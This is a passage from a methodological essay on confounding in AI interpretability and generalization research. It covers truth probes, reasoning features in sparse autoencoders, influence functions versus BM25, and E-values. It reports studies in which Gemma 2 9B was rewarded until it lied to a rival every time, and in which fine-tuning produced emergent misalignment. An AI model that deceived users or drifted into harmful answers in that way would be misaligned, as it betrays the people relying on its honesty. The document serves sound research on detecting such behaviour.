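Suppose a researcher trains a "truth probe" on conversations with the ally, where the model is honest, and uses it to detect lies told to the rival. With the ally, the secret bit and the required answer are always equal. The training data would be exactly the same for a probe meant to detect the required answer. With the rival, the two labels are always opposite, so for any probe trained on the ally alone,

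AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing a game with an ally and a rival until it lied to the rival every time. In the final layer, probes trained on conversations with the ally had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the truth could still be decoded from them. An AUROC near zero for the truth may therefore mean only that the probe follows the required answer.

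The second kind of probe had about twice as many training examples, some of them from conversations with the rival, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also contains the secret bit explicitly, so the probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it. Even with these caveats, the original conclusion does not hold, because the information was still present.

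Aliasing doesn't always make a probe fail. In two other models, probes trained only on the ally had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. The training data don't determine whether a probe will fail, and apparently minor details can. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama 3.1 8B under one version of the instructions. The first was trained on that version and the second on another. Both were perfectly accurate on new conversations with the ally, but on the same conversations with the rival, the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. Testing a probe on more data of the kind it was trained on can't reveal such a difference.

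The same objection applies to the misalignment directions from advice-trained models. If every harmful example in a model's training data was confident advice in a conversational style, the direction may represent harm, confidence or both. More datasets of this kind will keep producing the same direction in any of these cases. As with the overlap condition, only data in which one property appears without the other can distinguish them, such as confident advice that is sound or hesitant advice that is dangerous.

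### Injecting tokens to test a feature

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often choose features by a similar contrast. To find features for reasoning, they compare a model's worked solutions with ordinary text and select the features that are much more active on the solutions. But worked solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "therefore", so the selected features may respond to those words rather than to reasoning.

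Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether those words are enough to activate the features. They selected the 100 most promising features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that most activated it into ordinary text in several ways. They measured the change in activation with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. If the change was statistically significant, they classed the feature as token-driven when d was at least 0.8, partially token-driven when it was from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven when it was from 0.2 to 0.5.

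Between 45% and 90% of the features fell into one of these three groups. The 90% figure depends on the lenient threshold for the weak group, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by whichever insertion method had the largest effect, which made features more likely to qualify by chance. Counting only strong effects, the share was between 23% and 66% in the 14 combinations from their main experiments. That is still a large share of the features one might otherwise have labelled "reasoning".

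The test shows that certain words are enough to activate a feature, but not that the feature responds only to those words. A feature might become active both at the word "wait" and when a model reconsiders a step without using that word. So Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had passed the test. They used another language model to hypothesize what each feature responded to and then to write two kinds of counterexample: ordinary text that should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning that should not. Every feature failed this second check, and many turned out to respond to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic tone.

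None of the 248 features passed, so it is unclear whether any feature could have. The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and it could tailor them to the feature. A positive control would help, such as a feature that other experiments have already tied to an abstract property. If that failed too, the test would be too strict to be very informative about reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features, since a model might spread its representation of reasoning over many of them.

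Researchers could run the same test on the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues linked to emergent misalignment. They would insert the tokens that activate it most into harmless text, and paraphrase misaligned answers to remove those tokens. If the feature stayed inactive on the harmless text and active on the paraphrased answers, it probably isn't just detecting particular words. Steering can't settle this, because amplifying a feature that detects villainous language might also make a model write like a villain.

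## Correlations across prompts and training documents

Researchers can also look for correlations across the prompts one trained model answers, or the documents it learned from, instead of training models on different data. They don't assign the features of those prompts and documents, so the correlations can be confounded.

### Distance from the training data

The correlation of −0.73 that Li and colleagues found between distance and harm is of this kind. They started with 2,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and kept the 822 that drew a harmful answer from a model under instructions to be evil. They ran each prompt through the base model (here, the model before harmful fine-tuning) and recorded the activations h at the prompt's last token. They did the same for the training prompts and averaged the results into one point, the centroid c. A prompt's distance is

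d = 1 − cos(h, c).

After fine-tuning, a judge model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, divided them into groups of at most 20, and correlated distance with each group's average score. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation was only −0.07, so the models did not give noticeably more harmful answers to prompts near the training data until they had trained on it.

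The correlation is probably much weaker across individual prompts, because averaging 20 scores removes most of the variation between similar prompts. If the relation is linear and the remaining variation is independent, a correlation of −0.23 across individual prompts would produce −0.73 across groups of 20. The −0.73 also comes from the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Distance may therefore be useful for identifying risky kinds of prompt but unreliable for judging a single prompt.

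### The open-endedness check

Open-endedness can create a correlation between distance and harm only if it is related to both. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the open-endedness of each prompt, which is low for a request to translate a sentence and high for a request for a poem. For insecure code, they found no strong relation between this rating and distance, so open-endedness can't explain the correlation between distance and harm in that case, however much it affects harm.

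The more open-ended prompts were closer to the training data for the medical, financial and sports advice datasets. Askin and colleagues had found that such prompts also get more misaligned answers, so some of the correlation may be spurious. The open-ended prompts are probably closer because of their format, since these three datasets consist of people asking for advice, and such requests usually leave a lot of freedom in how to answer.

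The result of −0.07 before fine-tuning does not remove this worry. A well-behaved model gives harmless answers to both open-ended and narrow prompts, so an effect of open-endedness would have been hard to detect. The original model therefore fails the second condition for a negative control.

A better control is a model instructed to cause harm but not trained on harmful data. Li and colleagues instructed four models to be evil, tested them on all 2,000 prompts, and found an average correlation of −0.08. The fine-tuned versions of the same models averaged −0.75. If open-endedness caused the pattern, the instructed models should have shown it too. But their individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the models differed widely despite the near-zero average. Also, the fine-tuned versions were trained on insecure code, the one dataset that the first check had already cleared, so the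 comparison would be more useful for models trained on advice.

### Format in the distance measure

Even without confounding, the correlation doesn't show which kind of similarity matters, because activations reflect both format and meaning. The medical, financial and sports datasets were close together in activation space despite their different subjects. The insecure code was much farther away, and so were the advice and tastes that Li and colleagues had rewritten as code. So a prompt can be close to the medical data either because it concerns health or because it asks for advice.

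Small surface changes can have a large effect on a prompt's harm score, and distance from the centroid barely predicts that effect. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, 200 times each. This moved a question's average harm score over a range of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. The correlation between distance and harm score was between −0.12 and −0.06 for these versions, and between −0.23 and +0.07 for paraphrases. A direction fitted to the harm scores of other prompts predicted the scores better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75.

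### Influence functions

Researchers can also start from an answer and ask which training documents were responsible for it. The direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model and compare. That would take one training run per document, so researchers estimate the result from a single trained model with an influence function. For a training document z and a query z′ (a prompt with its answer), the score is

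I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L(z) is how fast the loss on training document z changes with each weight. Removing z lets the weights move in directions that raise the loss on z. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H estimates how far the weights would move, which is farther in directions where the average loss hardly changes. Multiplying the result by ∇L(z′) gives the change in the loss on the query z′, apart from a factor of 1/n, where n is the number of training documents. A positive score means that removing the document should make the answer less likely.

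The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upward in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that this usually doesn't hold for neural networks. The Hessian is also too large to compute, since it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. The simplest approximation leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients. More elaborate ones, such as TrackStar and K-FAC, estimate parts of it.

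An influence score estimates what an intervention on a training document would do. Even a perfect score would measure only the effect of the whole document, which combines many features.

### Word matching as a baseline

BM25 is a natural baseline for influence scores because it doesn't use the model. If it did equally well, the compute-intensive gradients would seem to add little. Whether it does depends on what the methods are used to find.

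Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared BM25 with TrackStar on an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's prediction. The researchers measured that change by training the finished model for one more step on each passage and recording how the probability of the correct answer changed. The two kinds of passages overlapped more in larger models and with more training.

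In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) created a case with a known answer. They taught a model invented functions that each return a fixed value, then asked about them in a format that the defining documents never use. They also added decoys, which were short documents that described a different function in the same format as the question. BM25 recovered 96% of the right documents, while EK-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC, recovered 6%. Without the decoys, the figures were 100% and 59%.

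The task was easy for BM25 because each function has a unique name. EK-FAC failed largely because of how documents were scored. Averaging over a whole document favours short ones such as the decoys. The ordinary loss also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the token's predicted probability, so a token the model has learned well contributes little to the score. When Yu and colleagues removed that factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, EK-FAC recovered essentially all the right documents, even with decoys.

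They then chose 50 real facts that a small model had learned during fine-tuning, removed 11,522 training examples selected by each method, retrained the model, and measured how much its accuracy on those facts fell. Models retrained without any removal averaged 86% accuracy.

| Examples removed | Share of the fact-stating examples included | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All examples that state the facts | 100% | 9 points |
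| BM25's selection | 76% | 15 points |
| TRAK's selection, as published | 13% | 8 points |
| EK-FAC's selection, as published | 17% | 30 points |
| EK-FAC's selection, revised scoring | 28% | 46 points |

BM25 found most of the examples that state the facts, but retraining the model without them lowered its performance only a little. Removing the examples selected by EK-FAC, an influence method, lowered it much more, though few of those examples state the facts. BM25 may even have done better on this test than TRAK, another influence method, but its figure comes from only three retrainings and has a standard error of 5 points.

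Removing the examples EK-FAC selected also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kinds by 11 to 14 points. Yu and colleagues infer that some of the influential examples teach the pattern of an answer, such as that a question about a birthplace calls for a city. Such a pattern is broader than any one fact, but it is also close to format.

### Why agreement with BM25 is ambiguous

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents by BM25 and by influence for each of 100 queries. In OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. With a cruder influence estimate that used only gradients, the overlap was 1%. In BM25's top 100, 34% of documents were also in the top 1,000 by influence, but only 28% of the top 100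 by influence were in BM25's top 1,000.

Better estimates of influence agree more with word matching, but this doesn't show that the model responds to words rather than meaning. Documents about cats contain the word "cat", so rankings by influence and by word matching would overlap even if the model learned from what the documents mean. Complete agreement would leave the same ambiguity, because both rankings would pick out documents that have both the words and the meaning.

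Influence scores that disagree with word-based rankings don't necessarily track meaning. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training documents in 35 fine-tuned models and found little agreement between word-based and gradient-based methods. BM25, a word-based method, often matched documents because they repeated the same instructions or role-playing template. Gradient methods tended to group documents with a similar kind of response. Some groups contained both refusals of unsafe requests and answers about a model's knowledge cutoff, which share neither topic nor meaning.

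To separate the effect of shared words from the effect of shared meaning, researchers would have to retrain the model twice, once without the documents that share only the query's words and once without those that share only its meaning. Ranking the existing documents can't replace this if shared words and shared meaning nearly always occur together.

### Removing a property and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores against training data whose role they had tested. Their procedure has three steps:

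1. They divided the training text into sentences with a chosen property and sentences without it.
2. They trained one model on all the text and another without the chosen sentences, then kept the test questions that only the first model got right.
3. They computed influence scores for those questions and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property.

The properties were four points of English grammar and a large set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Each grammar question compares a correct sentence s⁺ with an incorrect one s⁻, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sentences were ranked by

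ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻),

which cancels much of the influence that comes from what the two sentences share, including their subject and most of their words.

The second step worked well for most of the grammar. In the largest model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 54.0% on words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, and from 58.7% to 44.5% on word order in questions. Guessing gives 50%. The exception was the choice of quantifier after "there are" ("few cars" but not "all cars"), which larger models still learned without the chosen sentences.

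Facts were harder to remove. Among those with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, even though the researchers had removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities. The second model lost 261 facts but also gained others, which made the net change smaller. For example, it might correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital because it had become less likely to choose Warsaw.

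Influence scores then recovered only some of the chosen sentences. Those sentences made up as much as 86% of the top ten for "there are", up to 51% for question order and for words like "anymore", and 30% for "himself" and "herself". For facts, the best figures were 35% with one text collection and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts.

BM25 scored 100% on "himself" and "herself". The two sentences in each pair differ only in that pronoun, so word matching retrieves sentences that contain the right one. A property that a single word identifies is therefore a poor test of whether a method detects anything deeper than words. BM25 matched the best influence method on question order and did worse on everything else.

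Many of the other highly ranked sentences were less directly relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". For Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the scoring gives a name more weight in a very short text.

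Some of these may not be errors, since indirect evidence may have shaped the model. Showing that it did would require removing those sentences too and retraining. The removals in the second step also change more than one thing at once. Removing the sentences with "anymore" takes away most chances to learn the word itself, as well as the rule about negation. The retrained model's failure confirms that the sentences mattered, but not that the original model had learned the rule from them.

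### A confounder that points the wrong way

When surface similarity can't be held constant, it helps to know which result the similarity favours. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. They crossed two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two approaches, finding a quantity that stays the same throughout a process and counting the same collection in two ways. Each of the four combinations had 500 problems.

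For each combination of topic and approach, a model trained on the same approach in the other topic was compared with one trained on the same topic using the other approach. Sharing the approach gave higher accuracy in all 20 comparisons across five base models, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, which crossed number theory and geometry with two other approaches, the average advantage was 14.3 points.

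Every training set served once as the same-approach set and once as the same-topic set. A set that was better for every purpose would therefore raise the same-approach and same-topic averages equally. This rotation doesn't balance surface similarity, which depends on the pair of sets, so Goudarzi and colleagues measured it. For each target problem, they found the most similar problem in the training set and averaged the similarity scores.

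| Similarity of problem statements | Same topic | Same approach |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, TF-IDF | 0.260 | 0.232 |
| First experiment, embeddings | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| Second experiment, TF-IDF | 0.306 | 0.116 |
| Second experiment, embeddings | 0.727 | 0.544 |

Suppose the observed advantage is the effect of sharing an approach, a, plus the effect of the difference in similarity:

10.8 = a + b(0.232 − 0.260).

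If similarity helps transfer, b is positive and the second term is negative, so a must be larger than 10.8. Similarity would then have reduced the advantage instead of creating it. This result is better than finding equal similarity, because the conclusion holds however strongly this kind of similarity helps transfer. In the second experiment, the gap in similarity was much wider, and the approach still performed better.

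The argument assumes that similarity helps. A problem that looks familiar might instead lead the model to use the wrong method, which would make b negative. This may have happened with Qwen3-4B. After training on the same topic, its accuracy fell below its starting level on all four combinations in the first experiment. Training on the same topic raised accuracy in the other four models, so similarity did no obvious harm in them.

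The comparison also covers only the problem statements, while the models trained on solutions. Two solutions that count a collection in two ways probably share phrases and a sequence of steps, even if one is about dice and the other about committees. Surface similarity between solutions could therefore favour the shared approach. The study provides good evidence that similarity between the questions is not the explanation, but it does not provide such evidence for similarity between the solutions.

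One combination, combinatorics problems about unchanging quantities, is also an exception. Its closest problem by embedding came from the same-approach set 52.8% of the time and from the same-topic set 47.0%. It also had the largest advantage for the same-approach set, 19.5 points. That advantage was still 5.6 to 12.0 points in the other three combinations, but leaving this one out upsets the balance that the rotation provides.

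### Adjusting and matching on measured similarity

A confounder that points the right way for the favoured explanation needs adjustment. For a correlation between distance x and harm y, researchers can remove the part linearly related to open-endedness w by calculating the partial correlation:

r_xy·w = (r_xy − r_xw r_yw) / √((1 − r_xw²)(1 − r_yw²)).

Li and colleagues reported no such adjustment for the advice datasets. If distance correlates at −0.73 with harm, and open-endedness correlates at −0.7 with distance and 0.7 with harm, the partial correlation between distance and harm is −0.47, so distance would still matter. If the correlations with open-endedness were −0.85 and 0.85, the partial correlation would be −0.03, and open-endedness would account for nearly all of the original correlation.

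Adjusting for a poorly measured variable removes only part of its influence. Suppose open-endedness explains the whole correlation in that second case, but the judge's ratings have a correlation of only 0.8 with true open-endedness. The measured correlations shrink from 0.85 to 0.68, and the adjusted correlation is about −0.48 instead of 0. A researcher would wrongly conclude that distance still had much of its effect after adjustment. Surface similarity is just as easy to measure badly, for example by using TF-IDF when the important resemblance is in the layout.

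Matching avoids assuming a linear relation. In the mathematics study, one could train only on same-approach and same-topic problems that are equally similar to the target problems. However, suitable problems may be scarce and unusual. Because the average similarities are 0.306 and 0.116, the matched same-topic problems would mostly be ones that hardly use the topic's vocabulary, and results for them might not hold for ordinary problems.

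Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. Embeddings and activations are as risky to adjust for as they are to use for matching training examples, because they contain meaning. The length and tone of a model's answers are also bad choices, because training can change them, so adjusting for them could hide part of the training's effect. Surface features of the prompts don't have that problem. Adjusting for them still leaves out any unmeasured features, but an E-value can be used to estimate how strong such a feature would have to be to fully explain the correlation.

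## E-values: how strong an unmeasured surface feature would have to be

In the 1950s, some people argued that smoking and lung cancer might share a cause, such as a gene or a hormone. Nobody could measure such a factor, but in 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong it would have to be to explain the link. It would have had to raise the probability of smoking ninefold, and every proposed candidate was much weaker (Díaz, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science*).

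The same kind of calculation can also weaken a causal claim. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protects against cardiovascular disease, but randomized trials later found that it raises the risk. A confounder only weakly related to the therapy, with an odds ratio of 1.13, could have explained the apparent protection.

An E-value reduces this calculation to one number, the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away a result. (The "e-values" in *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) are an unrelated concept from hypothesis testing.) No well-known study of how language models generalize reports an E-value, although researchers could calculate one from the rates they already publish.

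### The bounding factor

Suppose a fine-tuned model misbehaves more often on prompts close to its training data than on distant ones, and a critic suspects that some unmeasured feature of the prompts is responsible. Two numbers describe how strong this confounder is:

- a is how many times as common the feature is among close prompts as among distant ones.
- b is how many times as often the model misbehaves when the feature is present, comparing prompts at the same distance.

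If the feature has more than two levels, a is the largest ratio for any level, and b compares the levels with the highest and lowest rates of misbehaviour.

In the worst case, every close prompt has the feature and a share 1/a of the distant prompts has it. Let the model misbehave at rate q without the feature and bq with it, and let distance itself have no effect. The rate is then bq for close prompts and q(b/a + 1 − 1/a) for distant ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the bounding factor:

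B = (a × b)/(a + b − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that no confounder with these values of a and b can inflate a risk ratio by more than a factor of B. The true ratio is therefore at least the observed ratio divided by B. The proof covers confounders with any number of levels, sets of several confounders, and confounders whose effect differs between the two groups.

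When a and b are both greater than 1, B is smaller than either. A feature that is twice as common among close prompts and doubles misbehaviour gives B = 4/3, so when there is no real effect, it could make misbehaviour appear to rise by a third, but not to double.

### From the bounding factor to the E-value

To explain away an observed risk ratio RR completely, a confounder needs B to be at least RR. Many pairs of a and b satisfy this, and the E-value is the pair in which both are equal. Setting a = b = E gives

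E²/(2E − 1) = RR, or E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0.

The larger solution of this quadratic equation is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For RR = 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A confounder would need a risk ratio of 3.41 with both exposure and outcome to produce an apparent doubling by itself. If one association is weaker than 3.41, the other has to be stronger. For a risk ratio below 1, the formula uses its inverse.

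*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017), which introduced the name "E-value", also recommends calculating one for the confidence limit closer to 1. In one of its examples, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 8.7. The E-value is 7.26 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower limit. So a confounder with risk ratios of 3.0 could be enough to shift the interval to include 1, the value for no effect. If the interval already includes 1, the E-value for the limit is 1, because no confounding is needed.

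A small p-value doesn't imply a large E-value. VanderWeele and Ding compare studies of breastfeeding and two cancers. The link with childhood leukaemia had the smaller p-value, but its E-value was only 1.8, compared with 3.4 for the link with ovarian cancer in mothers. Likewise, a researcher can narrow the confidence interval by sampling thousands more answers from a model. This brings the E-value for the confidence limit closer to the E-value for the estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate any harder to explain by confounding.

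### A threefold difference between close and distant prompts

In an invented study, a model misbehaves on 36 of 300 prompts close to its training data (12%) and on 12 of 300 distant ones (4%). The risk ratio is 3, so the E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.45. The confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.59 to 5.65, and the E-value for the lower limit is 2.56. This interval treats each prompt as one observation. If the study sampled 100 answers to each prompt, the resulting 60,000 answers would not be independent observations.

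Fixing a and solving B = RR for b shows what other combinations would do:

b = RR × (a − 1)/(a − RR).

| How many times as common the feature is among close prompts (a) | Effect on misbehaviour needed to explain a ratio of 3 (b) |
|---|---|
| 3 or less | No effect is large enough |
| 3.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 10 | 3.86 |
| 50 | 3.13 |
| Found only among close prompts | 3 |

Whether 5.45 is reassuring depends on how strong surface features usually are. VanderWeele and Ding suggest calculating how much each *measured* confounder would have mattered if the researchers had left it out. Open-endedness is a good candidate here. Suppose 80% of the close prompts and 20% of the distant ones are open-ended, and open-ended prompts get harmful answers six times as often as narrow ones at the same distance. Then a = 4, b = 6 and B = 24/9, or 2.67.

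An unmeasured feature as strong as open-endedness could therefore reduce the ratio of 3 to 1.13, but not to 1. It could also reduce the lower confidence limit to well below 1 (1.59/2.67 is about 0.60). With this benchmark, an E-value of 5.45 is not very reassuring. If the strongest known feature had a = b = 1.5, B would be 1.13 and the same E-value would be far more convincing.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, recommend publishing such comparisons, for instance by listing the measured variables most strongly associated with the outcome. They give no general cut-off for a large E-value. What matters is how strong the unmeasured feature's associations are after adjusting for measured variables, so if a researcher has already adjusted for open-endedness, a feature that mostly accompanies it, such as asking for advice, may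 add little confounding.

If researchers measure distance from activations, which partly reflect layout, then layout may differ enormously between close and distant prompts, a problem that most medical confounders don't pose. In that case, a is large and the study falls near the bottom of the table. A surface feature would then need to raise misbehaviour only slightly more than threefold to explain the result, even though the E-value is still 5.45.

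### Correlations and average scores

When a study compares average harm scores instead of rates, VanderWeele and Ding approximate the risk ratio as RR ≈ exp(0.91 × d), where d is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations. A difference of half a standard deviation corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.58 and an E-value of about 2.5.

Controlling for a confounder reduces a plain correlation r to zero when the confounder's correlations with the two variables multiply to r. If those two correlations are equally strong, each must have a size of √|r|. That is 0.85 for Li and colleagues' correlation of −0.73, but only 0.48 for the −0.23 that might hold across individual prompts. Averaging over groups of prompts can also strengthen the confounder's correlations, so a benchmark for them has to use the same groups.

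Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, show how much a benchmark can help. In data on 1,461 Americans, people with low incomes were 1.27 times as likely to die during the study, which gives an E-value of 1.86 (1.21 for the lower limit). They also calculated a robustness value, a similar measure for linear regression that uses shares of variance instead of risk ratios. A confounder would have to account for 7.62% of the remaining variation in both income and death to explain away the difference in deaths. Using sex as the benchmark, they found that a confounder three times as strong would not explain away the association, even though 7.62% sounds small.

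### Features found only in the treated set

An E-value assumes that the confounder is no more strongly linked to the exposure than to the outcome. This assumption fails for a bundled treatment, because a format that comes with every harmful training example may never appear in the comparison condition. Then a is infinite. Dividing the top and bottom of the bounding factor by a gives

B = b/(1 + (b − 1)/a),

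which approaches b as a grows. The format needs an effect of only RR, not E. Ding and VanderWeele derive Cornfield's older conditions from the same limit: each of the two associations has to be at least as large as the observed risk ratio, however strong the other one is.

When Bakman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on advice about research data, for example, misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 2.4% to 31.2%. The risk ratio is 13, so the E-value is 13 + √156, or about 25.5. Few text features seem likely to have an effect that large. But if the training data had a feature that was absent from the original model's treatment, an effect of 13 would be enough to explain the rise.

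Training the same model on the physical-safety data raised the rate to 13.0%, 5.4 times the original, so even 13 is less safe than it may sound. If the effects multiply, something specific to the research data has to explain only the remaining factor of 2.4. A control training set estimates the effect of the shared features directly, so readers don't have to guess whether such an effect is plausible, as they do with an E-value.

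A more basic problem is that a format found only in the treated set violates the overlap condition. The true risk ratio is defined only if that condition holds, as Peña (2021) notes in *Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding*.

A large E-value doesn't rule out gating either. In the invented example of pure gating, the rates of 22% and 2% for chat messages give a risk ratio of 11 and an E-value of 21.5, yet the effect disappears when the advice is in a form.

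### Base rates near zero

A well-behaved model rarely gives harmful answers, so the denominator of the risk ratio is often close to zero. In the same experiments, training Qwen3-8B on research data raised misalignment on the privacy questions from 0.2% to 15.3%, which gives a risk ratio of 76.5 and an E-value of 152.5. That E-value is six times Llama's, even though the increase in percentage points is only about half as large.

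With 1,000 test questions, 0.2% is about two answers. The next table shows how much one answer more or less would matter.

| Misaligned answers before training, per 1,000 | Increase after training | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2 points | 153 | 305.5 |
| 2 | 15.1 points | 76.5 | 152.5 |
| 3 | 15.0 points | 51 | 101.5 |

A single borderline answer, which the judge model might grade differently a second time, can double the E-value while barely changing the increase in percentage points. The lower confidence limit for the risk ratio is less extreme than the estimate itself. If we treat the rates as 2 and 153 answers out of 1,000 each, the limit is about 19 and its E-value is about 37.5. That interval ignores variation between training runs, so the real uncertainty is greater.

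When the base rate is exactly zero, the risk ratio and the E-value are infinite. In the insecure-code experiment, an infinite E-value would reflect the original GPT-4o's good behaviour and would be no evidence about which feature of the training data changed that behaviour.

### The dispute over E-values

Epidemiologists disagree about whether E-values do more good than harm. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, object that the E-value adds no information because it is almost linear in the effect estimate. For large risk ratios, E is indeed close to 2RR − ½. They also argue that E-values can rest on unrealistic assumptions, that no general rule can say which values are too small, and that researchers may use an automatically calculated number as an excuse not to think about confounding. They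 would rather researchers discussed particular confounders and used existing methods with careful assumptions.

VanderWeele, Mathur and Ding (2019) replied in *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value*. Their longer article from that year, *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, accepts that the E-value is only a transformation of the estimate but defends it as an aid to interpretation, because few people can see at a glance how much confounding would explain a given risk ratio. Two studies might both report a ratio of 1.18, one with a lower confidence limit of 1.04 and the other with 1.12. Readers would probably treat them alike, but the E-values for those limits are 1.24 and 1.49.

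This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but a transformation can also make a result sound stronger than it is. Most readers would be more impressed by a confounder that needs to be "5.45 times" as common and as harmful than by "three times as often".

The E-value also depends on which groups are compared. A researcher who compares the closest tenth of prompts with the farthest tenth will usually get a larger ratio, and so a larger E-value, than one who splits the prompts in half. VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge this for exposures such as body weight, but reply that extreme groups also tend to differ more in their confounders, so a larger E-value is needed to show the same robustness.

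Evidence on how researchers use E-values gives both sides some support. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis later reviewed 87 papers that reported E-values. According to VanderWeele and Mathur, only 34 of those papers named specific confounders missing from the analysis, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate alone. But of 69 comparison papers from the same journals, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

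### Many weak features at once

Ioannidis and his co-authors also worried that dozens of modest confounders could together exceed a large E-value. Other critics worried instead that a small E-value makes a sound study look weak. Sjölander and Greenland (2022) argue in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* that both criticisms are right.

One study used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to examine a link between anti-inflammatory painkillers and later psychiatric diagnoses. The researchers assumed that 14 measured variables, such as age and type of cancer, were the only confounders, so they could treat these variables as unmeasured and calculate the true values of a and b. The risk ratio was 1.15 after adjusting for all 14 and 1.24 after adjusting for none, so the bias was only about 7%. The E-value was 1.79, but a was at least 9.93 and b was 261.

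The two numbers are so large because they come from comparing the most extreme combinations of all 14 variables, including some that very few patients have. Dividing 1.24 by the resulting bounding factor gives a lower bound of 0.13, which is useless. The confounders' strength far exceeded the E-value, but they explained only a small part of the association.

VanderWeele and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that someone young, rich and healthy in a safe country may well have one fifth the death risk of someone old, poor and frail in a country at war. They advise looking for better data if several strong confounders remain unmeasured. When a confounder has many levels, they suggest grouping them coarsely, for example into fifths, because adjusting for the groups usually removes most of the bias.

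The problem is likely to be worse for prompts than for patients, because some combinations of wording, length and layout may occur almost exclusively near the training data. The values of a and b for surface similarity as a whole could therefore be very large even if it explained very little. An E-value is more useful for one named feature, such as length grouped into four or five bands, after adjusting for the other features.

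### Sharper bounds

The bounding factor is a worst case, and researchers later looked for tighter limits. Peña cites Sjölander's *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2020) for the finding that some of Ding and VanderWeele's bounds cannot be reached given the observed data. This doesn't affect the E-value, which is calculated by setting the lower bound to exactly 1, because a true ratio of 1 is possible in that case.

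Peña's own method replaces a and b with two probabilities: M, the highest risk of the outcome at any level of exposure and confounder, and m, the lowest. If p is the share of exposed cases and r₁ and r₀ are the observed risks with and without exposure, the true ratio lies between

(p r₁ + (1 − p)m)/((1 − p)r₀ + pM) and (p r₁ + (1 − p)M)/((1 − p)r₀ + pm).

In the invented study, half the prompts are close, and the risks are 12% and 4%. Suppose the model misbehaves between 1% and 20% of the time on every kind of prompt. The true ratio is then between 0.54 and 6.4. A researcher may find the 1% and 20% limits easier to judge than a and b, because they are ordinary misbehaviour rates.

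But the interval always includes 1, because the method places no limit on how unevenly the confounder is distributed between close and distant prompts, so the method can never show that an association is too strong for confounding to explain. In Peña's simulations, Ding and VanderWeele's bounds were usually, but not always, tighter, and Peña suggests calculating both and reporting whichever is tighter.

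## Falsification tests set in advance

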